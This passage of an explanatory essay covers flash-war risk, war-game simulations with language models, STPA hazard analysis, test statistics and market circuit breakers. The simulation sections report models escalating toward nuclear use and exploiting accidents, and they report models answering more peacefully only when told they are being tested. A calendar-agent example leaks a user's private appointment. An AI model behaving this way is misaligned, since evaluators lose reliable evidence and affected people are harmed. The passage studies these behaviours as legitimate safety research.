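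Horowitz worries that automation could remove the human check that Petrov provided. A country that trusted its warning software might employ fewer watch officers, or the officers might stop questioning it. The software would also have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there are no records of real ones, so nobody could be sure how it would treat an unusual reflection off clouds.

### War games and language models

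In a war game that the research organisation RAND published in 2020, people commanded forces with different degrees of automation in a future crisis in Asia. The speed of the automated forces led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve and made threats by changing how much autonomy they gave their forces. Because people imagined how the machines would behave, the game can suggest how a crisis might go but not how likely that is. The same is true of written scenarios, such as the five between the United States and an adversary in Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*.

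In more recent simulations, language models make decisions as national leaders or their advisers. The models do not control drones, so these simulations do not test the split-second part of a flash war. They are relevant to what happens next, because the sceptics expect leaders to stop the escalation, and leaders may soon take advice from such models.

Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early simulation in 2024, which Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Eight simulated countries, all played by the same model, spent 14 days choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and ran each simulation ten times. Every model escalated at first, none reduced the tension over the course of a simulation, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most and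 was the only model not trained on human feedback. All five models are now obsolete, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation, and averaged the scores for each country.

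| Setting | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Normal settings | 6.37 |
| Much less randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 |

The instruction also eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation in these games depends partly on how the model is set up. But the results come from ten runs per setting with one small model, and tension still rose over the 14 days in every version. It is also a concern if an adviser behaves well only when somebody remembers to add the right instruction.

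*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more capable models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players announced an intended action, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the one announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

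At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. The models sometimes became less violent, but they never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. Only that player learned that it was an accident, so to the opponent the more severe move looked deliberate. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Some players treated their own accidents as an advantage because the opponent might now think they were more willing to take risks. In two games, an accident turned a severe move by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. In one of these, the model had described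 its attack as "strictly limited". This is the part of Payne's work closest to a flash war, because the opponent faced a more severe attack than the player had intended.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its games without one. In the games with deadlines, the models knew that a losing position would become final on a certain turn, though they had no less time to think. This fits Horowitz's concern about leaders who expect to lose quickly. Payne cautions that different scenarios had different deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story.

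The game's rules are a bigger reason for caution. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the difference between the two actions was larger. A large enough lead won the game outright. A concession usually lost territory, so it is not very surprising that no model made one. Real leaders have to live in their country after the conflict, and they can gain a good deal from compromise.

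The 95 per cent figure also depends on the length of the games. Players made about 31 decisions per game between them. If each decision had an independent 9 per cent chance of being a tactical nuclear strike, about 95 per cent of games would contain one:

1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95

The decisions were not really independent, but the calculation shows how a modest tendency can look extreme when somebody counts whole games.

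Models appear much less aggressive when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. When the same question was asked five times with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so a general who asked for advice once would not know whether asking again would produce the same answer.

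Models may also behave differently when a prompt shows that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to produce 32 scenarios. The average answer was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", it fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The chance of success had been the most influential fact for 17 of the models, but after he added the sentence, the number of civilian victims was the most influential for 12. An obvious test may therefore make a model seem more peaceful than it would be in use. Payne's models might have seemed less peaceful than they would be in use, if they treated his crisis as a game to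 win.

### Agreements between rivals

The oldest remedy is a direct line between leaders, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A telephone call is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts four minutes, but it could keep leaders from escalating afterwards if each side believes the other's account of what went wrong. In Payne's games, only the player that suffered an accident could know it was one.

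Records could make such an account more believable. Altmann and Sauer suggest that countries install recorders in their weapons to help enforce a treaty requiring human control of those weapons. The recorders would store what the sensors detected and what the operators ordered, and a country suspected of violating the treaty would give encrypted records to an international body. The same records could show that an attack began with a malfunction, though probably not until well after a crisis.

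Rules of behaviour are meant to prevent false alarms. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which countries would share information about their use of military systems that rely on machine learning. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Similar rules for uncrewed vehicles could set minimum distances. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs 15 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, which is enough time for someone to ask what it is doing. A fast missile could cover the same distance in about a minute, so minimum distances would help less with missiles.

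Sharing information is risky because an opponent who knows exactly what makes a weapon fire also knows how to provoke it. Countries could more safely share rules about distances, signals and restricted areas than the criteria their software uses to recognise an attack. About 60 countries have endorsed a broader Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which Horowitz regards as the beginning of shared norms. Altmann and Sauer also considered an agreement among the leading military powers to limit encounters between swarms and rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubted that any country with such swarms would accept the loss of capability, and preferred a ban on autonomous weapons.

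Countries have gone furthest in committing to human control over nuclear launch decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made this commitment in some form, according to Jensen and colleagues. President Biden and President Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. It is an easy promise for most countries to make, since few leaders want to give up the decision, but other countries would find it hard to check whether it was being kept.

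A promise that covers only the final launch order would still allow a country to replace Petrov with software, because his job was to judge a warning, not to decide on a launch. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review goes further and commits the US to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Neither promise restricts automation in conventional forces, which Horowitz described as potentially the larger risk in a crisis.

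## Finding hazards before use: structured analysis and testing

Engineers look for faults before a system enters service by analysing its design and testing it. Analysis can identify possible accidents, but it can seldom predict how often they will happen. Engineers can use tests to set an upper limit on that frequency, though the limit applies only under conditions like those of the tests.

### Looking for parts that might fail

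In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with the individual parts of a system and list in a table how each could fail, what could cause the failure, and how it would affect the rest of the system. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A table for the Tornado lost in 2003 might include its transponder, which can fail to answer a missile battery's query. Engineers might score this failure 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and, because the cockpit instruments would not show it, 8 for difficulty of detection. The product is 216 out of a possible 1,000.

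A fault tree works downwards from the accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts put the accident at the top, write its possible causes underneath, and join them with OR if any one cause is enough or AND if all are necessary. They break each cause down the same way until they reach basic events, then look for the smallest combinations of these that would produce the accident.

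In a simple tree for the Tornado, a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft if its computer misclassifies the aircraft AND the aircraft does not answer the identification query AND the crew accept the classification. Suppose the chances are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. If the three events are independent, the chance of all three is

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000.

Scharre describes the accident similarly, as the failure of three separate, independent systems. But the computer classified the Tornado as a missile partly because the aircraft did not answer. If the computer misclassified only aircraft that did not answer, the first two events would always coincide, and the chance would be 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The tree's estimate would be too low by a factor of 20, even though it included all the right events. Careful analysts look for such links, but they can only allow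 for the ones they know about.

### Accidents in which nothing is broken

A more basic limitation is that both methods start from failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents that happened without any failure. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them during the crossing. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the cars, devices and ferries were all working.

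NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 for a similar reason. The lander's software had to switch off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally produced a signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

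An engineer could have added "signals before landing" to an FMEA table, but had little reason to, because the sensor was behaving normally. Measuring the software's reliability would not have helped either, because the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong.

### One command in four steps

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis in which engineers look for unsafe commands and missing feedback instead of broken parts. Nancy Leveson developed it in the early 2000s. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and computers have to keep a system within safe limits and can fail even when every part works.

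The order to bring an air-defence battery's launchers to "ready" is worth analysing because, in 2003, a Patriot battery fired after such an order and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

**Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is harm to something people value, such as the lives of friendly aircrew or of the troops the battery protects. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For a battery whose task is to stop ballistic missiles, the two main hazards are:

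- **H1:** The battery launches at something that is not an enemy missile.
- **H2:** The battery does not launch in time at an enemy missile.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to avoid words like "unsafe" and "unintended" here, because they hide the condition analysts need to specify. Analysts can turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, for example that the battery must launch only at enemy missiles. The two hazards conflict, since keeping the launchers on standby prevents H1 but causes H2.

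**Draw the control loop.** A control loop consists of a controller, the commands it issues, the process it controls, and the feedback that reports the result. The controller also has a "process model", its picture of the current situation. For a person this is a set of beliefs, and for a computer a set of stored values. A simplified version for the battery has three controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback needed |
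|---|---|---|
| **Tactical director** | Order launchers to ready or standby | Radar tracks, firing mode, launcher status |
| **Battery crew** | Set the launchers and the firing mode, approve or stop shots | The same, plus the director's orders |
| **Battery computer** | Fire | Radar data, identification replies, mode and launcher settings |

Analysts can already check whether each controller gets the feedback its commands depend on. The effect of the director's order depends on the firing mode, so analysts need to find out how the director learns which mode each battery is in.

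According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in only four ways. To list the unsafe commands, analysts consider all four for each command and state the circumstances that would make it unsafe.

| Way of being unsafe | "Bring launchers to ready" |
|---|---|
| **Nobody gives the command** | The launchers stay on standby while an enemy missile approaches (H2) |
| **Somebody gives the command** | The battery is in automatic mode and has a false or friendly track that it classifies as a missile (H1) |
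| **Wrong time or order** | The order comes before the crew has switched from automatic to semi-automatic mode (H1), or too late to stop an enemy missile (H2) |
| **Wrong duration** | The launchers stay ready after the threat has passed, and a false track appears (H1), or they return to standby too soon (H2) |

The second row shows the danger that arose in 2003. In automatic mode with a false track, the order causes a launch that nobody has approved. In semi-automatic mode, the same order only prepares the launchers, and in automatic mode with a real enemy missile, the battery fires as intended. Analysts can find the dangerous combination by going through the possible settings one at a time, without assuming that the launcher, the computer or the radio is broken.

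They also keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. Otherwise they might have crossed this one off because the launchers were normally on standby.

Finally, analysts identify the **scenarios** that could lead to each unsafe command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the lander's crash backwards in this way. The computer switched off the engines in the air because its process model showed the lander on the ground. The model was wrong because vibration from the unfolding legs had triggered an early touchdown signal.

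For the order to "ready", the scenarios might include these:

- The director thinks the battery is in semi-automatic mode, because headquarters has no display of the mode or because nobody checks it in a hurry.
- The director knows the mode but uses "ready" in its everyday sense of being prepared.
- The track is false, or it belongs to a friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified.
- Somebody else knows that the aircraft is friendly, but the information does not reach the battery.

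Accounts of the F/A-18 accident differ on whether the track was false. Hawley thought it was, while CNA reported in 2018 that the computer had misclassified the F/A-18 itself, which a radar aircraft was tracking as friendly at the time. In both accounts, the battery fired automatically after the order to bring the launchers to ready. A requirement that bringing the launchers to ready must never be enough to cause a launch would therefore cover both versions. To meet it, designers could make the battery return to semi-automatic mode whenever its launchers come to ready. They would then have to check that the extra step did not take too long when a real missile was approaching.

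This example looks easy in hindsight. Commanders had introduced the standby rule only days earlier, after the loss of the Tornado, so an analysis from before the war might not have included it. Because the rule changed the control loop, somebody would have had to repeat the analysis during the invasion, although for a single command that means filling in a table with four rows.

### Comparisons and recent uses

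Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. They also write that in some cases, the analysts did not know an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. Such blind comparisons are the most persuasive because the analysts cannot use hindsight. Leveson (2003) had earlier judged an STPA analysis more complete than a fault tree for the same system. But these assessments come from people who developed and teach the method.

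*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a more independent test. Twenty-one students applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA to the software of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students found more safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer, contrary to the developers' claim about cost. They considered the three methods about equally easy to use. The experiment was small, and counting requirements does not show whether the extra ones would prevent accidents. Most of the students were also new to the methods, so experienced analysts might be faster.

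Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI systems. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a language model that manages a calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The model moves the meeting, then reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The harm comes from combining tools that each worked correctly.

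Doshi and colleagues started from the loss of privacy and derived a rule that no email may contain details its recipient should not see. A separate program would check each action against the rule before allowing it, so safety would not depend on the language model following instructions. They tested the idea in a mathematical model, using software to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added. They had not yet built the checking program for real agents, and it would rely on every piece of data being labeled correctly.

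*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published safety argument for advanced AI and identifies causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Language models can also carry out hazard analyses, which creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of one such tool. The hazards include a tampered system description steering the analysis and a report being emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

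### The analysts' picture

The main weakness of STPA is that analysts can examine only the system they have drawn. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and they note that a control diagram does not usually show which parts are physically close together. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag on one switch hid the light for another. A control diagram would not show this connection, because no command or feedback runs between a tag and a light. Most diagrams would omit interference between two nearby radars for the same reason. Perrow's theory predicts the most trouble from hidden paths like these.

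Analysts can partly get around this by asking what would happen if feedback were wrong, which they can do without knowing the cause. If they ask what the crew would do without knowing that a valve was closed, the answer applies whether the indicator light is hidden or burnt out. They can also ask what a false track would cause without predicting the interference that produces it. But they can only ask about feedback that appears in their diagram.

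*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, a version that also models how developers build a trained system and what its internal functions do. Ordinary STPA, with its less detailed diagram, found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, though DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. An even more detailed diagram might reveal more hazards, so analysts can't tell from a finished table how many are missing. They also can't write down the rule a trained system uses to choose its commands.

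### The rule of three

Engineers need a record of use or tests to estimate how likely a scenario is, because STPA does not produce probabilities. The simplest case is a series of tests with no failures.

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

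(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 trials, the limit is about 1 in 100. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. A single failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

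The programs that students wrote for Knight and Leveson's experiment each passed 200 random tests, which puts an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on each program's failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The worst program later failed just under 1 per cent of a million tests, which is within that limit, but the first 200 tests had not revealed the problem.

Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument about ultra-reliable software follows from the same arithmetic. A common target for an aircraft's most critical systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate this. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand running side by side. If a failure did occur, the engineers would correct the program and then have a new one to test. Butler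 and Finelli concluded that nobody can establish such low rates by experiment. The software may still be safe, but confidence in it has to come from something other than test results.

### How far driverless cars have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for driverless cars. They worked out how far the cars would have to drive without a death, injury or crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. To estimate how long this would take, they assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

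| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Death** | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| **Reported injury** | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| **Reported crash** | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

Some deaths will happen however good the cars are, so a more realistic aim is to estimate the death rate. Estimating it to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove the cars are safe by test-driving them before selling them.

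Real fleets have since become much larger than 100 cars. In 2018, CNA could cite only a study of a little over a million miles, in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though never at fault. Waymo reported driving 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, about 31 million of them from July through September. At that pace, it would pass 275 million around the end of 2026 without adding any cars.

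The company also reported about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers in the same places. The company made this comparison itself, but it draws on enough miles to be meaningful. The figures for deaths are much less conclusive. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo over those 127 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in the table.

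Some people have died in crashes involving automated cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Analysts have to decide whether to count a death like this, which the software did not cause. The figure for human drivers includes every death, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to use the same rule for both kinds of driver.

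The company also drove these miles with many versions of the software, on routes and in weather it chose. They are good evidence about the service so far, but weaker evidence about the next version in a new city.

### Low rates and many chances

Even a low failure rate can mean many accidents if the system is used often enough. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million encounters will produce about 100 failures on average, and usually between 80 and 120 if failures are independent. American driving causes only about one death per 92 million miles, but Americans drove about three trillion miles in 2013, and nearly 33,000 people died.

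Exposure also determines how much testing is enough. If an air-defence system passes 30,000 test encounters without a mistake, the upper limit on its error rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, it could still mistakenly attack up to about 100 of a million friendly aircraft. To bring the expected number below one, the military would need three million test encounters without a mistake.

The physicist Richard Feynman found disagreement about such rates while serving on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lowest. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

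The shuttle's record could not have justified the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, which puts an upper limit of about 1 in 8 on the risk of losing one on a given flight. NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure. The record of other rockets was more informative. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches, or about 1 in 24.

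By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39 per cent.

A low calculated failure rate can be as misleading as a low guess. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. When a calculation and experience disagree this badly, the calculation most likely left something out.

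### Making rare failures happen sooner

Engineers can simulate rare conditions instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. They can also cause faults on purpose or ask people to attack the system.

Testers can run a million encounters in a simulation without endangering anyone, including situations too dangerous to stage. But when the rule of three is applied to simulated trials, its result holds only for the simulated world. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in Graz, Austria, whose pedals kept breaking even though the real aircraft had the same pedals. The software did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. The omission was noticeable only because the pedals broke.

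In fault injection, engineers cut the power, delay a message or corrupt data to see how the rest of the system responds. Suppose a delay between two programs occurs once in 100,000 runs and causes a failure one time in ten. Ordinary testing would reveal the failure about once in a million runs, but if engineers force the delay every time, they will see the failure in about one run in ten. The fault that took down Amazon's DynamoDB needed a delay of this kind. Fault injection can show what a delay would do, but not how often one will happen, and engineers can't test every combination of faults.

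In adversarial testing, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. Scharre cites researchers who created images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but that an image classifier identified as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Random testing would almost never produce such images, and a designer relying on human eyesight would not think of them.

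The rule of three does not apply when adversarial testers find nothing, because they did not choose their trials at random and a real attacker may be more skilful. But the same arithmetic shows how persistence helps an attacker. If each attempt to fool a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

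All three methods work better when engineers know where to look, which they can learn from the STPA scenarios. For the Patriot battery, one test would be to put the system in automatic mode, feed it a false missile track and order the launchers to ready. Engineers could have run this test in an afternoon, but ordinary target practice might never have included it.

### When tests differ from use

Even the best tests cannot cover everything. Scharre cites estimates that software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines on average, and that rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. At those lower rates, the more than 20 million lines of code in the F-35 fighter would still contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may never matter, but those that do often appear only under conditions the testers did not reproduce.

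According to Scharre, when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. Everyone knew the line existed, but no test had revealed its effect on the software. The hours the aircraft had flown without crossing it, however many, did not test for this failure.

War can change the failure rate in a less obvious way. Suppose an air-defence system makes a mistake in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, but in 1 of every 100 when an enemy is jamming it. It has about a 74 per cent chance of passing 30,000 ordinary test encounters without a mistake, and its makers would then report an upper limit of 1 in 10,000. If the enemy jams a tenth of its encounters in war, the real rate is

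0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000, ten times the supposed limit. Over a million encounters, that means about 1,000 mistakes. The testers did the arithmetic correctly, but the rule of three assumes that trials resemble use, and an enemy has every reason to make sure they don't.

It also assumes that trials are independent. Engineers may learn little more from a thousand flights over the same range, in the same weather and against the same targets, than from a few. If the weapons share a flaw that only fog triggers, tests on clear days will not reveal it.

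Trading firms can test a program against recorded prices, but the traders behind those prices cannot respond to its orders. Such a test of Waddell & Reed's selling program would not have shown how its sales raised the trading volume. A simulated market can include other programs, but the firm has to guess their rules.

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) turned 565 possible sources of risk in military autonomous systems into questions that buyers and commanders can use as a checklist. They want tests to represent the expected environment as fully as practicable, and planners to check that a mission's length and area do not invalidate earlier risk assessments. For example, a drone that passed its tests on two-hour flights over a desert range would need a new assessment before an eight-hour flight over farmland.

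Such checks are harder to apply to a system that keeps learning after it enters service, because after a month in the field it may no longer be the version that passed the engineers' tests. CNA expected traditional testing to be unsuitable for weapons that adapt over time and called for new methods.

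## Limits that work when prediction fails

Engineers can limit the harm from a failure without knowing what will cause it. Knight Capital, for example, built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. It had a $2 million limit, but the limit could not stop orders. If it could have, it would have stopped them after about a second, even if the person who set it had not known about Power Peg.

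A limit can take several forms. A delay gives people time to see the result of one action before the next. A cap sets the maximum number of something, such as trades or missiles. Separation keeps a fault in one machine from reaching others, and a circuit breaker stops everything when a measurement crosses a set value.

Limits can also be combined. The 40 fully autonomous drones in the earlier illustration could make 480 wrong attacks. If each drone could attack only twice before a person had to renew its permission, the maximum would fall to 80. If the commander also launched ten drones at a time and checked the results before launching more, it would fall to 20. This calculation does not depend on what the flaw is or how likely it is. But the limits also apply when the drones are working properly, so a commander who needed 30 correct attacks quickly could not get them.

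The designer still has to choose the right thing to limit. Waddell & Reed's cap was 9 per cent of trading volume, so it rose with volume, just when a limit was most needed. A cap set as a fixed number of contracts per minute would not have risen.

### Price bands, market-wide halts and broker checks

US share trading is a good place to study such limits because trading halts are frequent and recorded in detail. In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing the first circuit breakers for individual shares with Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents a share from trading outside a band around a reference price. The reference price is roughly the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes.

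| Reference price | Shares in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 indices, and some funds | Most other shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Above $3** | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| **$0.75 to $3** | 20% | 20% |
| **Below $0.75** | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | The same |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands are twice as wide for the first group and for other shares priced at $3 or less. If the best offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to move it back. Otherwise the share's main exchange halts trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

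With these bands, Accenture's share price could not have fallen from about $40 to one cent within three minutes, as it did in the Flash Crash, because the bands would at first have blocked any trade below about $38. But the reference price follows the market, so a share can still lose most of its value in a day if it falls slowly enough.

Separate rules halt the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close.

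| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| **7%** | 15-minute halt, but only before 3:25 p.m. |
| **13%** | Another 15-minute halt, but only before 3:25 p.m. |
| **20%** | Trading ends for the day |

In May 2010, the first threshold for halting trading was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and it applied only before 2:30 p.m. The Dow reached its lowest point shortly after 2:45, down just over 9 per cent, so the rule would not have halted trading even if the fall had been a little larger. The present rule would have, because the S&P 500 fell by more than 8 per cent. A 15-minute halt might not have helped, since prices began to recover within minutes and the halt would have held them near their lowest point.

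Other checks apply before an order reaches an exchange. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name, without checking them first. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, ended this. A broker must now have automatic controls to reject any order that would put the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks like a mistake, or appears to duplicate another order. The broker must also block orders that break certain trading rules, let only authorised people use its systems, and report trades immediately to its surveillance staff. It must control these checks directly and review them every year.

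The limit on the total matters most for a fault like Knight's. Each of Knight's child orders was small and would have looked normal on its own, so a check on individual order size would have missed the problem. But the rule lets each broker decide what limits are appropriate, and it was already in force when Knight lost $460 million.

### Two halts that made trouble

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US shares fell steeply after Asian markets fell overnight. The E-mini had already fallen by its overnight limit of 5 per cent and stopped trading for the five minutes before the stock market opened, when traders most wanted a guide to prices. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange then opened late. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and funds, and most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds.

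An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that people can trade as if it were one share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, some shares had halted or not yet opened, so the firms could not trade them or see reliable prices for them. Many firms bid very low prices for the funds or did not bid at all. Sell orders then pushed the funds to the bottom of their bands. This halted trading in the funds too, and firms lost another way to protect themselves against losses. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded about 26 per cent below its previous close, although the published index was never down much more than 5 per cent.

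The halts also slowed the recovery, because a fast rise triggers a halt just as a fast fall does. Suppose a fund worth $100 has dropped to $74, and its price can rise by only 5 per cent between halts. Getting back to $100 takes seven rises with six halts between them, or at least half an hour. Exchange rules limited how much further the reopening auctions could move prices. The exchanges later changed these rules so that a halt continues, and the permitted range widens, until buyers and sellers can agree on a price.

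Each halt made sense for the individual share. Halting the shares in a fund separately from the fund itself caused the trouble, and this is the kind of interaction Perrow expected safeguards to create. Still, the one-cent trades of 2010 did not recur, and nobody can say how far the funds would have fallen without any price bands.

China's stock exchanges had a shorter and worse experience with their market-wide breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5 per cent threshold soon after 1 p.m. and the 7 per cent threshold within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it took about a quarter of an hour to reach the first threshold and, after the halt, a minute or two to reach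 the second. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

### Whether people sell to beat a halt

Once the Chinese index had fallen by 5 per cent, a further fall of about 2.1 per cent from that level would close the market until the next morning. Investors who had to sell that day therefore had a reason to sell immediately, and their sales made the closure more likely. Economists call this a magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price.

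In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) argued that traders may bring their orders forward when a halt looks close, which can increase price swings and the chance of a halt. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the mere existence of a breaker makes the market more likely to reach its threshold.

The Chinese regulator said there had been some magnet effect but denied that the breaker was the main cause of the fall. The speed of the second fall on both days fits a magnet effect well, but the weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders were also frightening investors. Investors also had plenty of orders ready after the 15-minute halt, which would make the first minutes of trading busy even without a second threshold.

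US evidence is less alarming. The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, but the index did not go on to reach the next threshold, at 13 per cent, on any of those days, whereas the Chinese index had fallen rapidly to its second threshold of 7 per cent. An industry working group concluded that the US halts had calmed the market and reported no significant magnet effect. However, exchanges took part in that review of their own rules, and on three of the four days the index reached the first threshold within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the halt.

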